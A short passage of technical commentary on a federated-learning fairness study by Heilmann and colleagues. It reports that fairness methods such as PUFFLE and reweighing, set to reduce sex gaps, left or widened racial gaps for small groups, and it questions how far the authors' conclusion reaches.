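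In the value-bias test, federation more often left the largest racial gap with small groups (Alaska Natives and American Indians, and people in the "other" category). The shift towards "other" was stronger with PUFFLE and strongest with reweighing, though both methods had been set to reduce the gap by sex, not race. Heilmann and colleagues take this as evidence that current methods fail when clients disadvantage different racial groups. The test does show that a federation cannot rely on protecting one attribute to protect another, but not how well these methods would work if clients set them to protect several racial groups at once.
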